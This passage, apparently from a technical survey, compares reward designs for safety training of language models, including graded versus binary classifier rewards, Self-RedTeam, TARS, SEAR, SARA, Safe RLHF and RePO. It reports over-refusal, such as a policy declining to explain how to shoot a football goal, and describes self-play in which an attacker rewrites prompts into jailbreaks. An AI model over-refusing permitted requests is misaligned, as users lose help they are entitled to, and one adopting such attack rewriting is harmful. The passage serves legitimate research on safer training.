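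All the test prompts, including the harmless ones, have adversarial wording. Measuring how either policy treats plainly worded questions would require a separate test, such as XSTest.

### Binary verdicts and graded scores

Qwen's verdict-only reward is binary, with no difference between a slightly unsafe answer and an appalling one. A graded reward uses the classifier's probability instead. When Lee and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama 3.1 8B, the final attack success rates, reported earlier, left the benefit of grading uncertain. The earlier checkpoints make a better case for it:

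| Training step | Run 1, graded | Run 1, binary | Run 2, graded | Run 2, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.3% | 30.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 300 | 4.0% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 16.7% |

*Attack success on HarmBench; the original model's rate was 28.7%.*

The graded reward did better in all six comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the last row alone, but weaker than six separate experiments would be, because checkpoints from the same run are related.

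The likely reason is that a binary reward often scores every answer to a prompt the same, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, all eight answers to a prompt get the same verdict about 92% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of groups from harmful prompts had identical rewards under the binary reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the graded one. Qwen's filter removes prompts with uniform verdicts in advance, but the problem can return as the policy improves and more groups become uniformly safe.

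Graded rewards have a weakness too, because they can train the model on meaningless differences between answers. Suppose four harmless answers get harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The rewards differ by at most 0.02, but after division by the group's standard deviation the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update is then as strong as it would be for a real difference in harm. A developer could ignore groups whose rewards differ by less than a small threshold, or divide by a fixed number instead of each group's standard deviation.

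Grading the harm doesn't make a policy helpful, either. The graded policies beat the original model in only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and the binary policies in 27.5% and 33.9%. The two policies rewarded with WildGuard's probabilities did somewhat better, at 40.3% and 45.2%. But one of them refused 59.1% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and the other 19.6%, compared with 28.7% for the original model.

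As in Qwen's experiment, results improved with a separate helpfulness score, which Lee and colleagues added for harmless and general prompts. The win rates rose to 59.4% and 53.2%, and attack success on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. The two policies still over-refused, rejecting 42.8% and 22.9% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same reward recovered much of the lost helpfulness, but the policies still won less than half of their comparisons with the original model.

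### Other ways to combine the scores

Qwen's hybrid uses the verdict to cap the helpfulness score. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, includes a baseline that multiplies the two scores instead. It turns Qwen3Guard's verdict into G, which is +1 or −1, and combines it with a completion score C:

R = C · G − 0.5(1 − C)

If C is 1, the reward is G. If C is 0, the reward is −0.5 whatever the verdict, so the policy learns nothing about safety from a group in which every attempt is incomplete. An incomplete attempt still scores better than a complete but unsafe one. Before using this formula, a developer would have to decide whether refusals count as complete, since their reward depends on it.

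A points system makes the trade-offs easier to see. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response 1.5 points if the prompt is harmful and 0.5 if it is merely sensitive. Complying with a sensitive prompt adds one point, so a safe refusal earns 0.5 points there, while a safe response that complies earns 1.5.

### What to do with "controversial"

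Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", has to be converted to a number before training can start. Qwen's verdict-only reward treats controversial content as unsafe. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, does the same but adds a reward that penalises refusing safe requests and answering unsafe ones.

The technical report is ambiguous about how the hybrid reward treats controversial content. The formula penalises "unsafe" content, which could mean everything not labelled safe or only what Qwen3Guard labels "Unsafe". A controversial answer gets −10 under the first reading and its full helpfulness score under the second, so anyone reproducing the result should test both.

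The strict choice makes refusing more attractive. Suppose 70% of a policy's attempts at a helpful answer are safe, 20% are controversial and 10% are unsafe:

| Reward | Attempt, controversial counted as unsafe | Attempt, controversial counted as safe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Hybrid, helpfulness 1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −5 |

When the reward is the verdict alone, strict treatment triples the average gain from refusing, from 0.1 to 0.3. Under the hybrid reward, an attempt scores higher than a refusal in both cases. Strict treatment is therefore easier to justify when the reward also includes something that discourages refusals.

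A third option is to give controversial answers partial credit, such as 0.5 in the verdict-only reward or a cap of −3 in the hybrid. The −3 cap would rank a controversial answer above a refusal but usually below a safe, helpful answer. The idea is reasonable, but Lee and colleagues list three-level rewards among the designs they didn't test, so there is little evidence for it.

Partial credit also assumes that "controversial" means moderately harmful, but because of how Qwen built the label, it may only mean that the classifiers disagreed. Before choosing a reward value for these answers, a developer can read a few dozen that the policy produced. If most would be acceptable in the finished product, counting them as unsafe would train the policy to avoid answers the developer wants. If many are harmful, the strict setting is the better choice.

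## Rewarding refusal on harmful prompts and compliance on harmless ones

Qwen's hybrid reward penalises every refusal and its other reward penalises none, although refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others. A prompt-dependent reward applies different scoring rules to prompts labelled harmful and prompts labelled harmless, so developers can reward correct refusals and penalise over-refusals in the same run. However, the prompt label is a second label that can be wrong.

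### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta used an early version of this idea for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Meta tagged the training prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. The reward for an answer was then

R = S if the prompt is tagged or S < 0.15, and R = H otherwise

where S is the safety score and H the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, with higher being better. Before training, Meta converted R to an unbounded scale and standardised it.

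The condition S < 0.15 is a backup for catching harmful answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. When it misses an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt, H alone sets the reward. The threshold's precision was probably lower on untagged prompts than on the test set, because unsafe answers to them are rarer.

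The switch makes the reward jump. If an answer to an untagged prompt has an H of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 when S is 0.16 but 0.14 when S is 0.14. For a very unhelpful answer with an H of 0.05, the same drop in S wrongly raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.14. Such answers are probably rare enough not to matter much.

On tagged prompts, the helpfulness model has no influence on the reward, so the safety model alone determines whether a useful safe answer scores higher than a bare refusal.

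### Self-RedTeam's four-case refusal reward

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe, scores refusals directly. It uses all three of WildGuard's labels, for prompt harm, answer harm and refusal. The reward has two main parts:

- The harm part is +r_harm for a harmless answer and −r_harm for a harmful one.
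- The refusal part is +r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a harmless one, and −r_refusal for the two opposite cases.

The policy also gets a small reward for keeping its private reasoning separate from its answer. If r_harm and r_refusal are both 1, the main parts add up as follows:

| Prompt label | Answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
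| Harmful | Harmless, not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful compliance | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless compliance | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful, not a refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The second row shows the main difference from Qwen's hybrid, which rewards a safe, useful answer to a harmful prompt more than a refusal. WildGuard narrows the difference slightly because it counts redirecting the user as a refusal. The reward also has no helpfulness score, so a low-effort answer to a harmless prompt gets the same reward as an excellent one.

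The 26,000 training prompts come from the plainly worded parts of WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The even split limits the reward for refusing everything. If p is the harmful share, a policy that always refuses earns r_harm + (2p − 1)r_refusal on average. If r_harm and r_refusal are both 1, an even mix gives this policy 1 point out of a possible 2. With five harmful prompts for every harmless one, as in Beam's safety training, it would earn 1.67 and have much less to gain by answering harmless prompts.

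### One model as attacker and defender

Half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones go straight to the policy. The rest go first to an attacker, which rewrites them to be harder to handle, and the policy then answers as the defender. The same model plays both roles. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's harm and refusal rewards, so it gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless prompt. It gets a further reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original.

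Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at any Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, meaning any point where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this version, an unsafe answer scores −1 and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If the defender answered even one prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be at most −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

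For the harm and refusal rewards above, the argument holds only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal. If they are equal, an unsafe answer to a harmless prompt and a refusal both score 0, as in the table, and the contradiction disappears. The guarantee also covers only what the classifier labels unsafe, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

Sharing one model saves memory but can weaken the attacker. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rewrite about 25% of prompts sampled from training, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less.

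### Safety and compliance after training

Liu and colleagues trained five models. The table covers three of them, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed.

| | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Qwen2.5 7B: after | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Llama 3.1 8B: after | Llama, safety removed: before | Llama, safety removed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 48.9 | 67.5 | 21.4 | 99.1 | 24.0 |
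| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 30.3 | 17.9 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 47.8 | 13.8 |
| Attack success, HarmBench (direct requests) | 16.3 | 4.4 | 16.3 | 4.4 | 74.7 | 4.8 |
| Compliance, harmless adversarial prompts | 99.2 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 80.6 |
| Compliance, safe XSTest prompts | 94.8 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 92.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 16.3 |

*All figures are percentages. The first two rows use adversarial prompts. The harmless adversarial prompts are from WildJailbreak.*

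The rate of harmful answers fell sharply in every case, though Qwen2.5 7B still answered almost half of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts harmfully. WildGuard supplied both the reward and some of these scores, but scores from other judges also improved, as discussed in a later section.

Over-refusal depended on how the harmless prompts were worded. The two ordinary models answered slightly more of XSTest's plainly worded prompts and fewer of the harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Compliance on the jailbreak-style prompts fell most for the model without safety training, from 99.2% to 80.6%. The 80.6% is an average over eight checkpoints with a spread of about 7 points, so compliance could be noticeably higher or lower depending on which checkpoint a developer picks.

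### What the ablations show

The results above come from the full method, which adds supervised fine-tuning alongside the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data consists of 30,000 harmless prompts with the starting model's own answers, filtered with a classifier. Here is Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method removed:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Compliance, harmless adversarial prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
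|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 30.3 | 99.2 | 33.4 |
| Defender only | 59.4 | 17.4 | 98.5 | 22.9 |
| Self-play | 31.8 | 8.3 | 94.0 | 20.7 |
| Self-play without reasoning | 37.3 | 10.1 | 95.2 | 31.7 |
| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 56.6 | 20.2 | 99.2 | 35.6 |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 48.9 | 17.9 | 97.9 | 34.9 |

Training the defender alone, on a fixed set of prompts, cut attack success on WildJailbreak by 27 points. Self-play cut it by another 28 points and did better than defender-only training on all nine measures of harmful answers, but took about 45% longer.

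Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers added fine-tuning. Self-play then beat the defender-only version on just three of the nine measures for Qwen2.5 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. It kept a clearer lead on the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. The four-case reward on a fixed, balanced prompt set looks like a good first attempt for a developer with limited time, who can add the attacker later.

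The added fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5 7B's AlpacaEval score back up from 20.7 to 34.9, but the model also gave more harmful answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the original drop to optimising only for the game's reward. In their own ablation, however, self-play without the reasoning step used the same rewards for harm and refusal and still scored 31.7, so most of the drop probably came from teaching an ordinary chat model to reason in a new format.

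Removing the reasoning caused a different problem for Llama. Compliance with harmless adversarial prompts fell to 52.8% for the ordinary model and 47.0% for the one without safety training. A developer who tested over-refusal only on XSTest would have missed this drop, because both models still answered more than 92% of its safe prompts.

Fine-tuning also helps explain the drop to 80.6%. Without it, after self-play, the same model complied with 91.8% of the harmless adversarial prompts, but attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 53.6% of the time instead of 24.0%. The fine-tuning seems to have made this model refuse more often in general.

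Replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard in the full method made Qwen2.5 7B somewhat safer. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%, and eight of the nine measures of harmful answers improved, while the ninth stayed the same. Compliance on XSTest fell from 96.0% to 94.9%, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 34.9 to 33.8. These changes, averaged over three runs, are small and seem to reflect greater caution as much as a more accurate classifier.

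### TARS and ambiguous prompts

TARS, short for Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety, gives each kind of prompt its own grader. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, start from Qwen2.5 1.5B and first fine-tune it lightly on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then run GRPO with the reward

- f · s for a harmful prompt
- f · n for a harmless prompt

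where f is 1 if the output has the right reasoning format and 0 otherwise. The safety score s comes from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates the answer from 0 to 1 in each of several categories of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, s is 1, and otherwise s is one minus that rating. The score n comes from an open helpfulness reward model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

TARS needs no refusal label. A refusal of a harmless prompt loses reward because the helpfulness model gives it a low score. On a harmful prompt, a refusal and a safe, useful answer both score about 1. Each prompt's harmful or harmless label comes from its dataset, so no classifier has to judge the prompt during training.

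In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its maximum, the reasoning became much shorter, and the policy began to refuse harmless questions. When a user asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model reasoned about players injuring one another and declined to explain.

Kim and colleagues therefore added harmless prompts, half of them ordinary instructions and half what they call ambiguous prompts, which sound harmful but are not. The ambiguous prompts come from an easier part of OR-Bench. One asks for a tutorial on making a parody account of a public figure that nobody could mistake for the real one. Adding the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals on XSTest without making the policy less safe, most clearly when at least half of the training prompts were harmful.

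The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. Raising it made the policy safer, but the policy also refused more and reasoned less. Across these mixes, TARS balanced safety and compliance better than supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also did better than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model more than five times its size, in tests with four kinds of jailbreak attack.

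When Kim and colleagues used the helpfulness reward model for both harmful and harmless prompts, the results lay close to the same trade-off curve but covered less of it. Using a separate reward for each type of prompt mainly gives the developer more control, because changing the prompt mix then moves the policy further towards safety or compliance.

### Scoring the reasoning separately

TARS checks only the final answer for harm. SEAR, from Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also scores the reasoning, but in an unexpected direction. On harmful prompts, the policy earns more for harmful reasoning and more for a safe answer. If M is the moderation service's highest harm rating for a piece of text, the rewards are

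- min(M, 0.3) for the reasoning
- 1 − M for the answer.

The limit of 0.3 stops the policy from increasing its reward by making its reasoning more and more harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a helpfulness model's score and a prompted language model's check for refusals.

Kim and Kumar argue that a model should be able to reason through the harmful reading of a prompt and still return to a safe answer, just as a model solving a mathematics problem can follow a wrong idea and recover. They found that existing reasoning models either avoided harmful readings or pursued them and gave harmful answers.

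Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole output did not work. The policy soon learned to answer safely but kept making its reasoning more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where its answers became less helpful. Skipping outputs whose answers were already fully safe caused the opposite problem by making the reasoning less harmful. SEAR instead calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applies each only to its own tokens.

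The final 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts. A version rewarded only for safe answers scored 0.892, the version with one summed reward 0.910, and a 7-billion-parameter TARS model 0.909.

These differences need some caution because of how the measure works. It is the quadratic mean

√((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

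which is lenient towards lopsided results. A model that refuses everything, with a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, would still score 0.71. A model with 1.0 and 0.8 would score 0.906, slightly above one with 0.9 on both.

SEAR's answers also scored well on safety when Kim and Kumar replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. They averaged 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts and 0.815 on another, compared with 0.894 and 0.798 for the summed reward. The lead is small, and the moderation service that scored these answers also supplied the training reward. SEAR would be a poor fit for a product that shows users the model's reasoning, because the training deliberately makes that reasoning more harmful.

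Neither TARS nor SEAR gets its safety score from an open classifier, although their formulas could use an open classifier's probability instead.

SARA does use one. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, score both the reasoning and the answer with Granite Guardian, and they reward safe reasoning where SEAR rewards harmful reasoning. On a harmful prompt, the reward is

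½ · C · A + ½ · Y

where C and Y are the safety scores of the reasoning and the answer. A measures how early the model recognises the harmful request and decides to refuse or redirect it. A separate judge looks for the first sentence that does so. If a quarter of the sentences come before it, A is 0.75, and if no sentence does so, A is 0. With a C of 0.8 and a Y of 1, the first case earns 0.8 and the second 0.5. On harmless prompts, another language model rates how strongly the answer refuses, and a full refusal earns nothing.

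Zhou and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The comparison below is with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer.

| Model | Training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Helpfulness, OR-Bench hard | Helpfulness, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B | None | 79.8 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| | RECAP | 98.8 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| | SARA | 95.4 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
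| DeepSeek-Qwen2 14B | None | 64.0 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| | RECAP | 96.6 | 99.6 | 93.0 |
| | SARA | 95.0 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

SARA greatly reduced over-refusal in the smaller model but left it somewhat less safe than RECAP did. The larger model already rarely over-refused, so it had little room to improve.

SEAR and SARA reward opposite kinds of reasoning, yet each reduced over-refusal compared with an answer-only reward on at least one model. Perhaps just making the model work out whether a request is harmful before it answers helps. No experiment here trains the same model both ways, so it is unclear which kind of reasoning is better to reward.

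### What a wrong prompt label costs

All these designs depend on knowing which prompts are harmful. A wrong label makes the reward apply the wrong rule, and the damage depends on the design. The table shows roughly what each answer would earn if the graders judged every answer correctly. For Self-RedTeam, r_harm and r_refusal are again 1.

| Design | Harmless prompt labelled harmful: helpful answer | Harmless prompt labelled harmful: refusal | Harmful prompt labelled harmless: harmful answer | Harmful prompt labelled harmless: refusal |
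|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 if the backup catches it, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TARS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SARA | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a harmless prompt is mislabeled as harmful, Self-RedTeam's reward directly trains the policy to over-refuse, since a refusal scores 2 points more than a helpful answer. Because a helpful answer normally contains no reasoning about harmful intent, SARA's reward also favors refusal, though less strongly. Under TARS or Llama 2's rule, the two responses receive equal reward, so the policy loses the incentive to help but isn't pushed to refuse.

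Labelling a harmful prompt as harmless is the worse mistake for TARS and SARA. Neither checks answers to prompts labelled harmless for harm, so a policy that gives harmful help on a mislabelled prompt earns close to the full reward. Adding a harm check on those answers, like Llama 2's backup, would remove much of the risk. Self-RedTeam always checks the answer for harm, but with equal weights the harm penalty only cancels the bonus for complying. A developer using its reward should set r_harm above r_refusal so that refusing earns more than harmful compliance.

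A few random errors do little damage. Suppose a share e of some type of harmless prompt carries a harmful label. Under Self-RedTeam, refusing these prompts earns an average refusal reward of (2e − 1)r_refusal, and complying earns (1 − 2e)r_refusal:

| Share mislabelled | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.98 | +0.98 |
| 6% | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| 30% | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −0.20 |

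*r_refusal is 1.*

Refusing becomes the better choice only when more than half of the prompts are mislabelled. But a classifier's errors tend to cluster, as WildGuard's did on López-Ávila and colleagues' harmless prompts. Even where it flags only 6% of one type of prompt, it may flag nearly all prompts of some narrower kind. If the policy can recognise that kind, it will learn to refuse it, and a low overall error rate will hide the problem.

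Rewriting prompts makes labelling harder. Self-RedTeam sensibly labels each prompt after the attacker has rewritten it, since a rewrite can change what the prompt asks for. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original label. But the attacker gains from WildGuard's mistakes. If the attacker turns a harmless prompt into a harmful one that WildGuard still labels harmless, it earns the reward for keeping the label, and the defender loses points for correctly refusing.

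Labels that come with a dataset can be wrong too. The harmful prompts that Kim and colleagues generated for TARS include a request, in mock-Cockney slang, for a way to give a nasty person a good fright without anyone noticing. Many people would consider that harmless.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gives Beam's judge the intent of the original request along with the conversation. The judge then doesn't have to guess the intent from adversarial wording, though the original intent may no longer fit a heavily rewritten prompt. A developer could keep the original label, also run a classifier on the rewritten prompt, and drop the refusal part of the reward wherever the two disagree. The harm part can stay, because it depends only on the answer. Reading a sample of the disagreements by topic before training would also help, since the policy would probably learn to handle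 recurring topics wrongly.

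## Balancing helpfulness reward against cost

The rewards in the last two sections combine labels, caps and points that a developer sets by hand. A cost model gives a continuous score, so the developer needs to decide how much weight to give harm relative to helpfulness. That weight can stay fixed for the whole run or change as the policy's answers become more or less harmful.

### A fixed weight

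The simplest reward subtracts a constant multiple of the cost:

r = R − ν · C

Here R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost and ν is the weight. The table applies three weights to invented scores for three possible answers to one harmful request.

| Answer | R | C | Total, ν = 0.01 | Total, ν = 1 | Total, ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed | 6 | 5 | 5.95 | 1 | −44 |
| Safe and helpful | 4 | −1 | 4.01 | 5 | 14 |
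| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 0.04 | 4 | 40 |

The harmful answer gets the highest reward at a cost weight of 0.01, and the refusal does at 10. The safe, helpful answer gets the highest reward only at weights between about 0.33 and 1.33. A developer can't reuse that range with another cost model, because doubling every cost would halve both ends of the range. The reward also keeps rising as cost falls, even after an answer is already safe, which is why the refusal comes out ahead at high weights.

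Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on Alpaca-7B (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare each trained policy with the original model. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced policies, but these still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF's adaptive weight.

### The constraint and its multiplier

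Safe RLHF starts from a stricter goal, which is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer a policy might write, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_C = E[C] + d

The constant d is a safety margin. If d is 0, the mean cost must be at most 0, and if d is 3, it must be at most −3.

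The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective, multiplied by a weight λ that can't be negative:

minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ, the quantity −E[R] + λ · J_C

Training alternates between two updates. The first holds λ fixed and trains the policy on R − λC, as it would be with a constant weight. The second changes λ to increase the Lagrangian, so λ grows when the policy violates the constraint (J_C is positive) and shrinks when the policy meets it with room to spare (J_C is negative).

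The slope of the quantity with respect to λ is J_C. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and by the chain rule the slope with respect to ln λ is λ · J_C. With a step size α, this gives the rule in their appendix:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.1 and d is 0.

1. The mean cost is +2. The logarithm rises from 0 to 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, so λ becomes exp(0.2), or about 1.22.
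2. The mean cost is now −1. The logarithm changes by 0.1 × 1.22 × (−1) = −0.122, to 0.078, so λ falls to about 1.08.

The policy update also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce oversized updates. The cost's share of the total weight is then λ/(1 + λ), which rises from 50% to 55% and then falls to 52% in this example.

In the real runs, λ changed more slowly. Dai and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the next two, and they estimated the mean cost with a moving average, so one unusual batch had little effect. They also set d to 3 after the first round. With that margin, the mean cost of −1 in the second step would count as a violation, and λ would rise.

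In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do just as well. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) prove in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that the constrained problem with a KL penalty has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian version, so a particular constant λ leads to the same optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage over fixed weights of 1 and 2 may therefore come from how its weight changes during training, or from the sweep having missed a good weight. In practice, the multiplier is useful because it searches for the weight during a single run.

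### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Over three rounds, Safe RLHF cut harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%, as mentioned earlier. Human evaluators also compared the policies in pairs. Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Over the three rounds, the policy gained 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. If those ratings predict direct comparisons, people would prefer the final policy to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 made the comparisons, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

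These gains are large, but the starting model was weak. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. A current model that already refuses most harmful requests has much less room to improve.

The main results don't include a separate over-refusal rate either. The test set includes prompts from the 14 harm categories and other open datasets, plus a tenth of the prompts that researchers wrote to attack the policy between rounds. A model could get a higher helpfulness rating on this mixture while more often refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, particularly since the annotation guidelines gave credit for well-explained refusals.

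### How an average can hide a harmful answer

Suppose a policy writes ten answers. Nine have a cost of −3 each and one has a cost of +20. The mean is (−27 + 20) / 10 = −0.7, so the policy meets a limit of zero and the multiplier falls, although one answer is extremely harmful. The policy would violate a limit of −3, but if the nine safe answers had a cost of −6 each, the mean would be −3.4 and the policy would meet that limit too.

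Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They tested it on a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer.

The problem also shows up after full training. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the released Safe RLHF policy based on Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50, yet 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2 3B, the mean cost was −6.92 and 23.3% of answers had a positive cost.

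### Penalising only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, changes what the penalty measures:

maximise E[R − λ · max(C, 0)] − β · KL

A safe answer contributes zero to the penalty, however low its cost, so it can't cancel out a harmful one. For the ten answers above, the average of max(C, 0) is 2, and the penalty weight rises instead of falling.

The change also helps avoid unnecessary refusals. In the first table, both safe answers would keep their helpfulness scores of 4 and 0 at every value of λ, so raising λ would lower the harmful answer's score but never rank the refusal above the safe, helpful answer.

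RePO sorts the answers in each batch by whether their cost is above zero. It can't apply the same cut-off to the cost's advantage, because an answer can be less harmful than average and still be harmful. It updates on helpfulness alone for safe answers, and on a balance of helpfulness and cost for unsafe ones. After each batch, λ increases by the step size times the average of max(C, 0), up to a maximum, and unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it never decreases.

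| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Cost at or below zero | Safe, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

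RePO did better on every measure, including GPT-4's ratings. Those ratings, on a different mix of prompts, are more convincing than the scores in the middle three columns, which came from the same Beaver models that supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca one because the Alpaca baseline is a policy that Dai and colleagues had trained and released.

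RePO depends heavily on the cost model's zero point because it penalises every safe answer that gets a positive score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that a Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of 466 safe test answers. Dai and colleagues measured much higher accuracy, roughly 86%, so the two tests may have used different scales or thresholds. Even at the lower error rate, a developer should check which safe answers score above zero before using RePO.

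### Requiring confidence in the average

A measured mean cost is only an estimate from a sample of prompts. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduce, adds a margin for that uncertainty:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final safety test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter constraint, in which the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit.
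3. Run the trained policy on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true mean cost.
4. Return the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

The upper bound is

U = mean + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test answers, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. For the ten answers above, s is about 7.3 and t is about 1.38 at 90% confidence, so U is roughly 2.5 and the policy fails.

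With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, however, U is about −0.4, so the policy passes even though 100 of its answers are extremely harmful. More data makes the developer surer of the average, but harmless answers still offset harmful ones in it.

At 90% confidence, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true mean cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers will try to write prompts that don't. The limit is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only to rank answers. They left out the terms that tie zero to the safety labels, so a mean cost below zero has no fixed relation to whether answers are safe. A developer who wants the guarantee to reflect those labels should keep the terms.

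With Llama 3.2 3B, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness in GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, with the rest tied. In one run at each of five cost limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Another 30 HC-RLHF runs with a smaller model at a limit of zero produced no violations. All 30 policies also passed the final test, so these runs don't show how often HC-RLHF would return no policy under a stricter limit.

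### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

RAD, a 2026 method, compares distributions instead of using the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe RAD's constraint as distributional dominance, which it enforces with optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two distributions are.

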